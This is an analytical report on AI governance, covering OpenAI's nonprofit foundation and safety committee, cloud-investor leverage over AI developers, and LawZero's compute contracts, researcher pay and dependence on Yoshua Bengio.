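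It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about these warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. The damage occurred during internal testing, before any public release, so a power to halt releases would not have helped. The committee's wider approval right might have covered the decision to restart the tests, depending on the wording of the unpublished contract.

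On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and paused some work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. This was one of the first times that an AI developer had publicly held back a model for security reasons, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced new safeguards and further steps to slow training, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. It began to release Astra in early September, but later that month decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

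These reports attribute the pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI as a company. They do not show whether the foundation or its safety committee demanded either step, approved it or was only told about it. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the committee has the final say on releases, including Astra's. If OpenAI followed that procedure, the committee must at least have accepted Astra's release. The article also notes that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

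The evidence about earlier models is better. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up a release on other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But he did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't judge how much they hurt the company.

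The 2026 decisions don't show whether the foundation could overrule management, because management chose to stop. A test would require the committee to block a model that Altman wanted to release while competitors were gaining customers. No such dispute has become public.

The committee also depends on the company for staff and information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them supervise the company. The memorandum lets the foundation demand staff and access to the company's technology without charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. So the committee could probably get more help if the board insisted.

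OpenAI also designated Astra as critical in cyber security before it had updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI was supposed to add rules for critical capabilities to the framework before any model reached that level. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

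Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member with deep technical knowledge and no seat on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders took it. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify. Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee's decisions this way, because OpenAI has published so little about them.

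### Hollow shell or powerful owner?

Critics argue that the nonprofit now resembles a corporate foundation, which gives away money and improves the company's reputation. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Taylor's testimony at Musk's trial supports part of this view. He called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

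Some of the foundation's spending also fits this description. It became a founding partner of a programme to help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay their shares from their own business funds. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but has not made clear whether its own contribution would come from the foundation. If it did, the foundation would lose more than a fifth of its 22% holding, while the other shareholders would lose nothing.

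The more favourable reading compares the outcome with the 2024 plan, under which the foundation would have become a rich shareholder without control. Instead, it can replace the company's board, block a sale or a change of mission, and halt a model. It can also fund medical research and work on AI risks on a scale that US$130 million in donations would not have allowed. Kolter's testimony about the two delays, given after Weissman spoke, weakens the claim that the nonprofit never uses its power.

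The foundation kept legal rights that let it stop OpenAI, so it is more than an empty shell. But most of the people who would have to use those rights also govern the company, and the only known attempt to use the nonprofit's power against the chief executive failed. It is unknown whether the foundation would stop OpenAI against management's wishes.

This is why outside supervision still matters. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and the memorandum entitles him to regular meetings with directors and managers. A state official has no shares in the company and no seat on its board. But he does face political pressure, and California's agreement mentions the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state.

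### Which of the causes apply to LawZero

LawZero faces the same shortage of money that started OpenAI's transformation. Even the lower estimate of the cost of a frontier-scale training run is about 24 times what LawZero's backers have given or promised, whereas Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was only about eight times OpenAI's total donations. Some pledges to OpenAI were never fulfilled, which is also a reason for LawZero not to count on the full Canadian and German commitment.

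But LawZero has no investors who could demand unlimited profits, make new funding conditional on a change of structure, or expect a stock market listing. Its employees own no shares that would lose value if the board delayed a model, so they lack one of the main reasons OpenAI's staff had to support Altman. LawZero also doesn't have two boards with conflicting duties. These protections would weaken or disappear if it created a company and sold shares in it.

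LawZero may depend even more on one person than OpenAI did. Its five outside directors could legally outvote Bengio, as four directors outvoted Altman and Brockman. But if the directors dismissed him, researchers might follow him to Mila or elsewhere, and Canada and Germany might reconsider their funding. The directors would then control an organisation with few staff, little money and an unfinished Predictor. They could prepare by ensuring that several senior researchers understand the whole system, and by asking funders to agree in advance to keep paying if the leader changes.

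OpenAI's mission was broad enough that its leaders could present a capped-profit company, and later an uncapped one, as a better way to benefit humanity. A purpose as broad as "safe AI" would give LawZero's leaders the same freedom to build a commercial agent.

LawZero may also lack the protection that saved OpenAI's nonprofit in 2025. Jennings and Bonta had clear authority over charitable assets and more than a year to negotiate. Corporations Canada has no similar role, and the Canada Revenue Agency would have little influence unless LawZero is a registered charity. If LawZero's members and directors agreed to a similar restructuring, the officials most likely to object would be its funders in Ottawa and Berlin, who might want the new company to succeed.

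## How compute suppliers and investors gain control over AI developers

Microsoft has never appointed a director of OpenAI, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found after a 15-month investigation that Microsoft has been able to influence OpenAI's commercial decisions since 2019 (*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). Microsoft acknowledged this influence, much of which came from supplying OpenAI's computing power. LawZero has no shares to sell to an investor, but it could come to depend on a supplier in the same way.

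The most detailed evidence on such deals comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024, it ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), omits many names to protect trade secrets, so it often describes a term without identifying who agreed to it. The staff did not assess whether any of the companies had broken the law.

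### How the investor gets its money back

A developer needs more computing power than it can pay for, so a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, invests in it. In return, the developer grants the investor various rights and promises to spend much of the money on the investor's servers, which FTC staff call "circular spending". According to the FTC, investment in the three partnerships it studied totalled more than US$20 billion by January 2025.

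| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | US$13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | US$8 billion | At least US$4 billion, not counting any commitment linked to Amazon's second US$4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | US$2.55 billion | At least US$3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. At least one of the cloud companies said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate deals, negotiated by different teams, but internal documents suggest the deals were linked. One company's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment.

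Investing in an AI developer costs a cloud company less if the developer spends the money on the company's servers. Suppose the company invests US$1 billion, the developer spends it all on the servers, and running them costs US$600 million. The company has its US$1 billion back and has in effect paid US$600 million for its stake. It saves money only if it had spare servers, since otherwise it could have sold the same hours to another customer.

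The investor also risks less than an ordinary lender. One cloud company noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted. The developer has no similar protection if the supplier fails to meet its commitments.

### What the developer gives up

Equity is the most familiar of the rights, but it often brings little formal power. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Microsoft had a right to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at US$92 billion. In their documents, some cloud companies discussed eventually buying their partner outright, though others were less enthusiastic.

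Cloud companies also receive a share of the developer's revenue. According to press reports, this can include sales through the developer's own API, the service that lets other companies' software query its models. A revenue share pays the investor before the developer makes any profit and gives the developer a reason to sell more.

An exclusivity clause can require a developer to buy all its computing from one company or to sell its models only through that company's cloud. Parity is a milder requirement that entitles the partner to whatever the developer offers elsewhere. One cloud company wanted new models at the same time as everyone else, with the same features and support. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a model through its own service until the model was available on the partner's cloud. This restriction could be awkward for a safety laboratory that might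 want to give a new model to a few trusted testers first.

Several partnerships gave cloud companies access to developers' models, source code or training methods. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Another planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. At least one deal let employees work inside the other company, which one participant described as the main way to pass on technical knowledge. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

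Consultation rights let an investor advise managers on important business decisions, and at least one partner also received advance notice of those decisions. A veto is stronger because the developer cannot act without the investor's consent. Personal ties can add to these rights, as when one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

Information rights are especially valuable to a competitor, and all three cloud companies build their own AI models. One received weekly data on its partner's revenue. Another said its partnership offered a "crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure, which helped it plan its chips and data centres.

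Finally, a developer may find it too slow or expensive to leave its compute supplier. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. Nvidia's CUDA platform works only with Nvidia chips, and Amazon rents out its Trainium chips only through its cloud. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, warned that partnerships like these "can create lock-in".

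Developers outside the partnerships may have trouble getting processors at all. In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed processors for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. A small nonprofit with uncertain grants is in a similar position.

### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

The CMA withheld the size of Microsoft's 2021 investment, but the other published figures imply that it was about US$2 billion.

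| Date | Money | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests US$1 billion | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and alone may commercialise the resulting technology |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests about US$2 billion | OpenAI may also commercialise the technology |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests US$10 billion | A contract of about eight years gives Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that include artificial general intelligence |
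| October 2024 | Microsoft reportedly invests US$750 million | OpenAI raises most of this US$6.6 billion round from other investors |
| January 2025 | OpenAI promises to buy more from Azure; amount withheld | Microsoft gets the first chance to supply new computing capacity, instead of exclusivity, but remains the only supplier for OpenAI's API |
| October 2025 | OpenAI promises to buy another US$250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft gives up its right to the first chance at new capacity |

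The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat after Altman's return and gave it up in July 2024. Its remaining governance rights were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor.

British merger law distinguishes between material influence, which is the ability to affect a company's policy, and de facto control, which is the ability to determine it. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not control. Because Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, there was no new change of control for the CMA to review. The CMA said its decision did not mean the partnership was harmless to competition.

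OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control over it. But in September 2024, while the two companies were renegotiating, it described Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs, which the CMA did not publish. OpenAI stood to benefit from each account when it gave it, so neither is very reliable alone. The CMA also read both companies' internal documents, however, and found that Microsoft's hold over computing had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

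In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. But Microsoft seems to have accepted OpenAI's deal with Apple.

The November 2023 crisis also shows the limits of Microsoft's power. OpenAI's directors gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal. The CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but judged that OpenAI's staff and executives had been important too.

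### Amazon's and Google's terms with Anthropic

Amazon invested US$1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and US$2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon announced another US$4 billion that November. It became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to offer future models through Amazon's Bedrock service, use Amazon's chips and help develop new ones. None of the supply and licensing terms was exclusive. Amazon gained the right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on important business issues.

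Google invested US$550 million in Anthropic in early 2023. Silicon Republic reported that in October Google agreed to invest up to US$2 billion more, with US$500 million at first and the rest over time. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes non-voting shares, loans convertible into more such shares, and non-exclusive agreements to supply computing and distribute Anthropic's models. Google, too, had a right to be consulted, set out in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter's rights only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

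Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It noted that Google had no votes or board seats, and that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The CMA never decided whether Amazon had influence, because it had no power to review Amazon's deal. Anthropic's British revenue was below £70 million, and Amazon and Anthropic's combined share of any British market was too small. Amazon's clearance is therefore much weaker evidence of Anthropic's independence than Google's.

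### The defence of these partnerships

Amazon's supporters argued that a minority investor cannot control a company that is free to buy and sell elsewhere. CCIA (2024), a trade association that includes Amazon and Google, told the CMA that Anthropic would remain separate, that the deal was not exclusive, and that Bedrock would give Anthropic another way to reach customers. Article 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, told the CMA that big technology companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny". The CMA's finding about Microsoft partly supports that criticism, because a company with few formal rights can still have a great deal of influence, but it does not show that Amazon had the same influence.

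Developers also benefit from these deals. Some received discounts much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, along with help from engineers and access to business customers. American regulators did not fully agree on the study. Commissioner Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part and emphasised AI's promise for innovation and growth (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Steptoe, a law firm, notes that cloud computing has no single monopoly supplier.

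The strongest part of the defence is that the developers later added other sources of computing. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial US$100 billion on AI infrastructure. Microsoft had agreed to waive some of its exclusivity to allow this. The CMA found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, and gave OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing as a main reason. In November 2025, Anthropic added Microsoft as a supplier.

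A developer with several computing suppliers depends less on any one of them, so each has less power to threaten it. But the developer still faces pressure to sell, because it needs more revenue to meet all its commitments. Anthropic promised to buy US$30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to US$5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply computing, were among the main investors in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round.

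### LawZero's deal with Hypertec and 5C

Hypertec and 5C are the two companies behind LawZero's planned dedicated computing facility in Canada. Hypertec makes servers, and 5C designs, builds and runs data centres. In a Hypertec announcement about expanding into Europe, 5C's chief executive, Jonathan Ahdoot, said 5C had built or refitted several North American data centres in 18 months and had also installed large groups of AI processors. This suggests that the suppliers can build what LawZero needs, although it is their own account.

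The important commercial terms are not public:

- Ownership. If LawZero owns the processors, it could keep using them after a dispute, perhaps in another building. If 5C owns them, LawZero is a tenant.
- Capacity. "Dedicated" suggests that LawZero won't share the facility, but not whether it will have hundreds of processors or thousands.
- Price. LawZero may pay market rents or something closer to the much lower cost of ownership.
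- Term. A long contract protects LawZero from price rises, but it could outlast the public money that pays for it.

Mila already works with both suppliers, Hypertec and 5C. In September 2025, it announced a Sovereign AI Research Hub at Hypertec's headquarters in the Montreal borough of LaSalle, with total investment of up to $250 million (Mila, 2025). Both companies will operate on the campus, where researchers and start-ups will get access to computing. It is unclear whether LawZero's facility will be part of the hub.

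This matters for LawZero's board because one of its members, Valérie Pisano, runs Mila. Hypertec and 5C are separate from Mila, so the Canadian conflict-of-interest rule might leave her free to vote on a contract with them, though LawZero could ask her to abstain. Hypertec and 5C are also too closely linked to each other to protect LawZero as two competing suppliers would.

Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing, whereas LawZero gets its money from Canada and Germany and its computing from Canadian companies. No supplier is paid with money it invested, but some of Canada's money returns to Canadian industry. If the funding agreement requires LawZero to buy computing in Canada, LawZero can't threaten to use a cheaper foreign supplier, and Hypertec and 5C will have less reason to lower their price.

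LawZero also relies on computing donated by Nvidia, and donors have no duty to renew their gifts. LawZero said access to high-performance computing would be "essential" for training and testing parts of Scientist AI at scale.

### What a supplier can get from a nonprofit

A compute supplier can ask a nonprofit for most of what cloud companies have obtained from AI developers, except shares. It can ask for payment in advance, which is in effect a loan from the nonprofit. It can also take security, which is a legal claim on particular assets if the nonprofit fails to pay. The claim would most obviously cover equipment and bank accounts, but if broadly worded it might also cover the model weights.

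Early access could be worth more than money to a data-centre company. It might ask to offer LawZero's guardrail to its customers some months before anyone else, or want a permanent licence to use the Predictor. An exclusive licence would be the most serious concession, because LawZero could then need the company's permission to give its safety technology to the public, even if it remained a nonprofit with the same directors and purposes.

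A supplier could also gain formal votes if LawZero made it a member as part of a deal. If LawZero has only a few members, the supplier could decide a close vote to elect directors or change LawZero's purposes.

The company that runs the servers has another kind of power, because it can physically access the machines that store the weights and could copy them. LawZero can reduce this risk by encrypting stored copies and keeping the keys, but the processors have to read the weights while the model is running. LawZero therefore also needs strict limits on which of the supplier's employees can reach the machines, and a way to check that the supplier follows them.

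### A three-year contract

A laboratory with 100 employees might rent 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for three years. The standard hourly price is US$5.50, the lower B200 price used earlier. The FTC reported that Google has publicly offered discounts of around 56% on some AI processors to customers who commit for three years. The same discount would cut the laboratory's hourly price to US$2.42.

1,000 processors × 26,280 hours × US$2.42 ≈ US$64 million

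Without the discount, the same hours would cost US$145 million. At 40% utilisation, the processors could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 257 days.

If the supplier cancels after one year to serve a richer customer, the laboratory still needs 17.5 million processor-hours and has about US$42 million left to pay for them. That money buys 44% of the hours at US$5.50 each, or 28% at the US$8.50 that Nebius charged in October 2026. Any training run in progress stops until the laboratory finds other processors.

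The cost of losing the contract also measures the supplier's bargaining power:

leverage = hours left × (replacement price − contract price) + cost of the delay

The first part of the cost is 17.5 million × US$3.08, or about US$54 million. If finding new processors and moving takes six months, the laboratory also pays around US$7 million in salaries while its main research is on hold. The total is US$61 million, more than the US$42 million left to pay on the contract. A supplier that could cancel freely might therefore demand a valuable licence to the model, and the laboratory might be better off agreeing. If another company offered the same long-term discount, the supplier's leverage would fall to the US$7 million cost of the delay.

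Better clauses could reduce most of these risks, though each has a weakness.

| Clause | Effect in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay monthly instead of a year in advance | If the supplier goes bankrupt, the laboratory loses at most about US$1.8 million in prepaid fees instead of US$21 million | The supplier may charge more |
| Nine months' notice before cancelling | The laboratory can finish even a GPT-4-sized run that has just begun | A bankrupt supplier may shut down sooner |
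| Supplier pays the extra cost of replacement | Covers the US$54 million price difference | Useless if the supplier cannot pay |
| Right to buy the processors at an agreed price if the supplier leaves | The machines can keep running | The laboratory needs cash, and the supplier's lenders may have a prior claim |
| No claim on the weights, and backup copies stored elsewhere | A billing dispute cannot cost the laboratory its model | The laboratory still needs processors to run it |
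| Right to end the contract if a main funder withdraws | The laboratory does not owe US$42 million it no longer has | The supplier takes more risk and may charge for it |

The laboratory could also split the work between two independent suppliers. If the smaller contracts earned discounts of only 40%, the three-year cost would rise by US$23 million to about US$87 million. The laboratory would still have 500 processors if one supplier left, although a GPT-4-sized run would then take about 17 months. This protection is expensive for a nonprofit, and good cancellation terms with one supplier may be a better use of its money.

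The right to leave the contract if a funder withdraws is particularly important for LawZero, because Canada and Germany have promised most of its money. Hypertec and 5C would probably resist such a clause, since they have to pay for the facility before LawZero pays them to use it. But if processors remain scarce, the two companies could rent the capacity to someone else, as one of the cloud companies in the FTC study planned to do if its partner defaulted.

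## Hiring and paying researchers

LawZero also has to compete for people. It aims to grow from about 40 staff to 100 within a year, and later to over 300. Reaching 100 would require a net gain of five people a month. If 15% of the staff left during the year, LawZero would have to hire about 70 people.

In April 2026, ResumeGeni's *Loizero* listed ten open jobs, most of them technical and one for a technical recruiter. LawZero has also advertised for someone to build a team of eight to ten people that would test Scientist AI independently of its developers. Applicants need at least ten years in machine learning, including five years leading technical teams, according to LawZero's *Director, Evaluations*. The large AI companies want the same people and also recruit from universities, where LawZero has found many of its researchers. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI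 Labs* that the companies are drawing away both professors and students.

### What LawZero pays

LawZero's adverts describe benefits but not salaries. In its *Legal Counsel* advert, LawZero offers a retirement contribution of 4% of salary, plus another 8% that the employee can take as savings or as a bonus, regardless of performance.

The job site JobLeads shows salary ranges for LawZero's *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)* and for two LawZero jobs from June 2025, *Senior ML Research Scientist Montreal* and *AI Safety Research Lead Montreal*. These ranges are probably the site's own estimates. Another site gives a range for LawZero's *Machine Learning Manager* and labels it an AI estimate.

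Other employers publish their pay. Clio's *Senior NLP Research Engineer* (2026) and GPTZero's *Machine Learning Engineer (GenAI, Toronto)* (2025) are job adverts from Canadian software companies, and the Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer* is from a San Francisco nonprofit. Inference Jobs' *Research Scientist Jobs in Montréal, Quebec, Canada* includes remote jobs at Runway, a New York company that makes AI video tools. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists jobs at Resolution, an AI safety employer with offices in Berkeley and London. The table gives yearly pay in thousands of Canadian dollars, converted at C$1.40 to the US dollar.

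| Job | Cash pay | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, safety research scientist (estimate) | 80–120 | None |
| LawZero, senior research scientist (estimate) | 90–130 | None |
| LawZero, research lead (estimate) | 120–160 | None |
| LawZero, machine learning manager (estimate) | 135–195 | None |
| Clio, senior research engineer | 155–209 | Not stated |
| GPTZero, machine learning engineer | 140–230 | Yes |
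| Center for AI Safety, research engineer | 196–280 | None |
| Runway, applied research | 364–532 | Not stated |
| Resolution, research engineer, remote | 197–1,033 | Not stated |
| Resolution, research engineer, in person | 330–1,302 | Not stated |

If the estimates are roughly right, a senior research scientist at LawZero earns about 40% less than a senior research engineer at Clio, based on the midpoints of their pay ranges. The Center for AI Safety pays about twice as much as LawZero, though it is in San Francisco, a far more expensive city. Even Resolution's most junior remote engineers earn more than LawZero's research leads. LawZero's pay therefore seems low for AI safety work as well as in comparison with the large companies.

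Much of the pay at the leading laboratories comes in shares. OpenAI and Anthropic advertise research salaries of several hundred thousand US dollars, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about US$1.5 million per employee that year. The average includes a few very large awards, so a typical employee may have received much less.

### One offer over four years

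Suppose a senior researcher has offers from LawZero and a large AI company. LawZero pays C$130,000 a year, the top of the estimated range, plus the extra 12% in savings and bonuses. The company pays US$350,000 a year (C$490,000) and grants shares worth US$2 million (C$2.8 million) in four yearly instalments, which the researcher keeps until the end of the four years. The company's figures are assumptions. The table shows four-year totals before tax, in millions of Canadian dollars.

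| | LawZero | Company, share price flat | Company, share price doubles | Company, shares become worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and savings | 0.58 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Shares | 0 | 2.80 | 5.60 | 0 |
| Total | 0.58 | 4.76 | 7.56 | 1.96 |
| Multiple of LawZero's offer | 1 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 3.4 |

The researcher earns more at the company even if the shares become worthless. If the company closed after two years and the researcher earned nothing for the next two, the company would still have paid 1.7 times as much in salary as LawZero would over all four years.

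Matching the company's salary alone for 50 researchers would cost LawZero C$24.5 million a year, compared with C$7.3 million at its own rate. If Canada and Germany spread their C$300 million over five years, the higher figure would use about 40% of each year's funding and leave much less for computing.

### What researchers have accepted

Some scientists accept lower pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist received and found that employers who let them pursue and publish their own research paid roughly 25% less. A discount of that size would account for more than half of the pay gap between LawZero and Clio. But the researcher in the example gives up 70% of the company's cash pay, and 88% of total pay if the share price stays flat.

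OpenAI's early tax filings show that a nonprofit can try to close the pay gap with companies by offering high salaries. In 2016, its first full year, OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than US$1.9 million. It paid Ian Goodfellow, who joined in March, more than US$800,000. Salaries and benefits made up over US$7 million of the roughly US$11 million it spent that year. Goodfellow still went back to Google in 2017. In 2019, OpenAI created a company and could then offer shares as well as cash.

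Companies have since offered the best-known researchers far more than a donor-funded laboratory could pay. In July 2025, Meta reportedly offered between US$200 million and US$1 billion each to members of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and they all refused. But one co-founder left for Meta later that year, and in January 2026 OpenAI rehired two more co-founders and another early researcher. Mint's *Battle for AI talent heats up* cites a source who said that most of the departures were about money. The refusals are weak evidence that researchers will work for less, because Thinking Machines had just raised US$2 billion and its founders owned shares in it. The competition continued in June 2026, when OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer from Google (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*).

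Large companies attract researchers with more than pay. Ai2's chief executive, for example, left to work on the largest models. Safety researchers who leave one frontier company often join another. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to distressed users before moving to Anthropic's alignment team. She reports there to Jan Leike, another former head of safety research at OpenAI (The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). LawZero would need to offer people like them enough computing to test their ideas, as well as a reasonable salary.

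### Legal limits on a nonprofit's pay

LawZero is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to grant. It can pay salaries, pensions and bonuses, but they must be reasonable for the work. The rules are stricter for American charities.

| | American public charity | Canadian registered charity | Other Canadian nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive pay to insiders | The insider must repay the excess and owes a 25% tax on it | The charity faces a penalty of 105% of the excess and may lose its registration | It may lose its tax exemption |
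| Public disclosure | Names and pay of leaders and the highest-paid staff | Pay ranges for the ten highest-paid jobs, without names | None required by tax law |
| Pay above US$1 million | The charity owes a 21% tax on the part above US$1 million | No equivalent tax | No equivalent tax |

The American excise tax took effect in 2018 and originally covered an organisation's five highest-paid employees. Since 2026 it has covered all employees. If OpenAI's nonprofit paid Sutskever US$1.9 million today, it would owe about US$189,000, adding 10% to the cost of employing him. A Canadian nonprofit without an American tax exemption does not owe this tax.

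These rules probably don't prevent LawZero from raising its pay. Pay can be reasonable if similar employers, including companies, would pay as much for the same work. The main obstacle is a lack of money, along with the embarrassment of asking governments to fund million-dollar salaries.

Pay disclosure would depend on LawZero's tax status. A registered charity has to file its yearly return within six months of its financial year-end or risk losing its registration, according to Mondaq's *T3010 filing goes digital*. If LawZero is a charity, outsiders will be able to check the job sites' estimates against its returns. But the form's top pay range is C$350,000 and over, so a salary of C$2 million would look the same as one of C$400,000.

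### Bengio's appeal to company staff

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had "trained on my work". He argued that safety teams at frontier AI companies were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He wrote that LawZero and similar organisations lacked time "and people like you".

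Bengio acknowledged that employees have good reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. The main objection to his appeal is that if the most safety-minded employees leave, the companies may train the same models with fewer people inside to push back. He replied that the companies' leaders had not acted as if they had a choice about racing. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September and described colleagues as almost resigned to the race, each trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

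The resignations that autumn suggest that money does not keep everyone. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares had vested. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and called for AI laboratories to be run like nuclear plants. Neither has publicly joined LawZero. People who resign in protest may not want a job in Montreal, and there is little public evidence so far that LawZero can hire them.

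AI companies' success could help LawZero recruit. A researcher who has already sold several million dollars of shares may care little about a lower salary, and Anthropic's planned stock market listing would let many more employees sell. But some will keep part of their shares. A former Anthropic employee who still owned C$5 million of its stock would lose money if LawZero published a damaging evaluation of Claude. LawZero could require new staff to disclose such holdings and bar them from evaluating companies whose shares they own, but this would exclude some of the people who know those systems best.

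### How shares would change employees' interests

Offering shares would make hiring easier, but it would give LawZero's staff the same financial reason to oppose the board that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Patriquin quotes Ramadori as saying that if rival models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles". Employees whose savings depended on sales of the product would lose money if that happened.

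Employees without shares could still gain from a conversion. Suppose LawZero planned to become a company worth C$1 billion and reserved 15% of it for 100 employees. Each would receive C$1.5 million on average, more than ten years' pay at the rate in the earlier example. Employees would have a strong reason to support the plan, and those who had accepted low salaries might feel they deserved the shares. They would have one disadvantage in fighting the board compared with OpenAI's staff in 2023, because they would not yet own the shares they hoped for.

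LawZero could keep people longer without giving them this interest by promising those who stay a fixed cash bonus, which would be the same whether or not LawZero sold anything. If 50 researchers each earned C$200,000 for staying four years, the bonuses would cost C$10 million, or C$2.5 million a year. But LawZero would have to set the money aside from the start, or employees would doubt that it could pay if Canada or Germany withdrew.

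Growth is another risk. If LawZero reaches 100 people on schedule, more than half will have worked there for less than a year. New employees who joined mainly to build capable agents could shift its priorities without any change to the board or the articles. Lower pay gives some protection by discouraging people who care mostly about money, but not those who want influence or an interesting problem.

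### Dependence on Bengio

LawZero has no shareholders, but it may still depend on one person, Bengio. It says in its job adverts that its scientific direction is based on methods he proposed. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that his growing confidence in Scientist AI came mostly from mathematical work he had done over the previous eight months. LoiZéro's *Une IA qui prédit, mais sans intention cachée* (2026), the French version of the July announcement, credits the safety paper to a team he directed.

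Bengio is also the person most likely to attract researchers and funders. This gives him influence that does not depend on ownership and that no by-law could limit. His resignation could do as much damage as his dismissal, so he could threaten to leave if the directors rejected a plan he considered essential.

Bengio's influence may protect the mission while he stays. He gave up a quieter academic life to work on AI risk and has no shares that would gain value if LawZero converted to a for-profit. But he could be wrong about the science, and employees who joined because they admired him may hesitate to say so. The planned evaluations team could act as a check if its director can publish bad results and does not depend on him for promotion or funding.

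LawZero has not publicly named a successor to Bengio. Ramadori previously ran BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that makes software for buildings, so he could take over the management, but he could not replace Bengio as LawZero's leading scientist. If Bengio left, the board would also lose its only AI researcher just when it had to choose a new scientific director. The Broad Institute avoided this problem because another founding scientist was ready to take charge.

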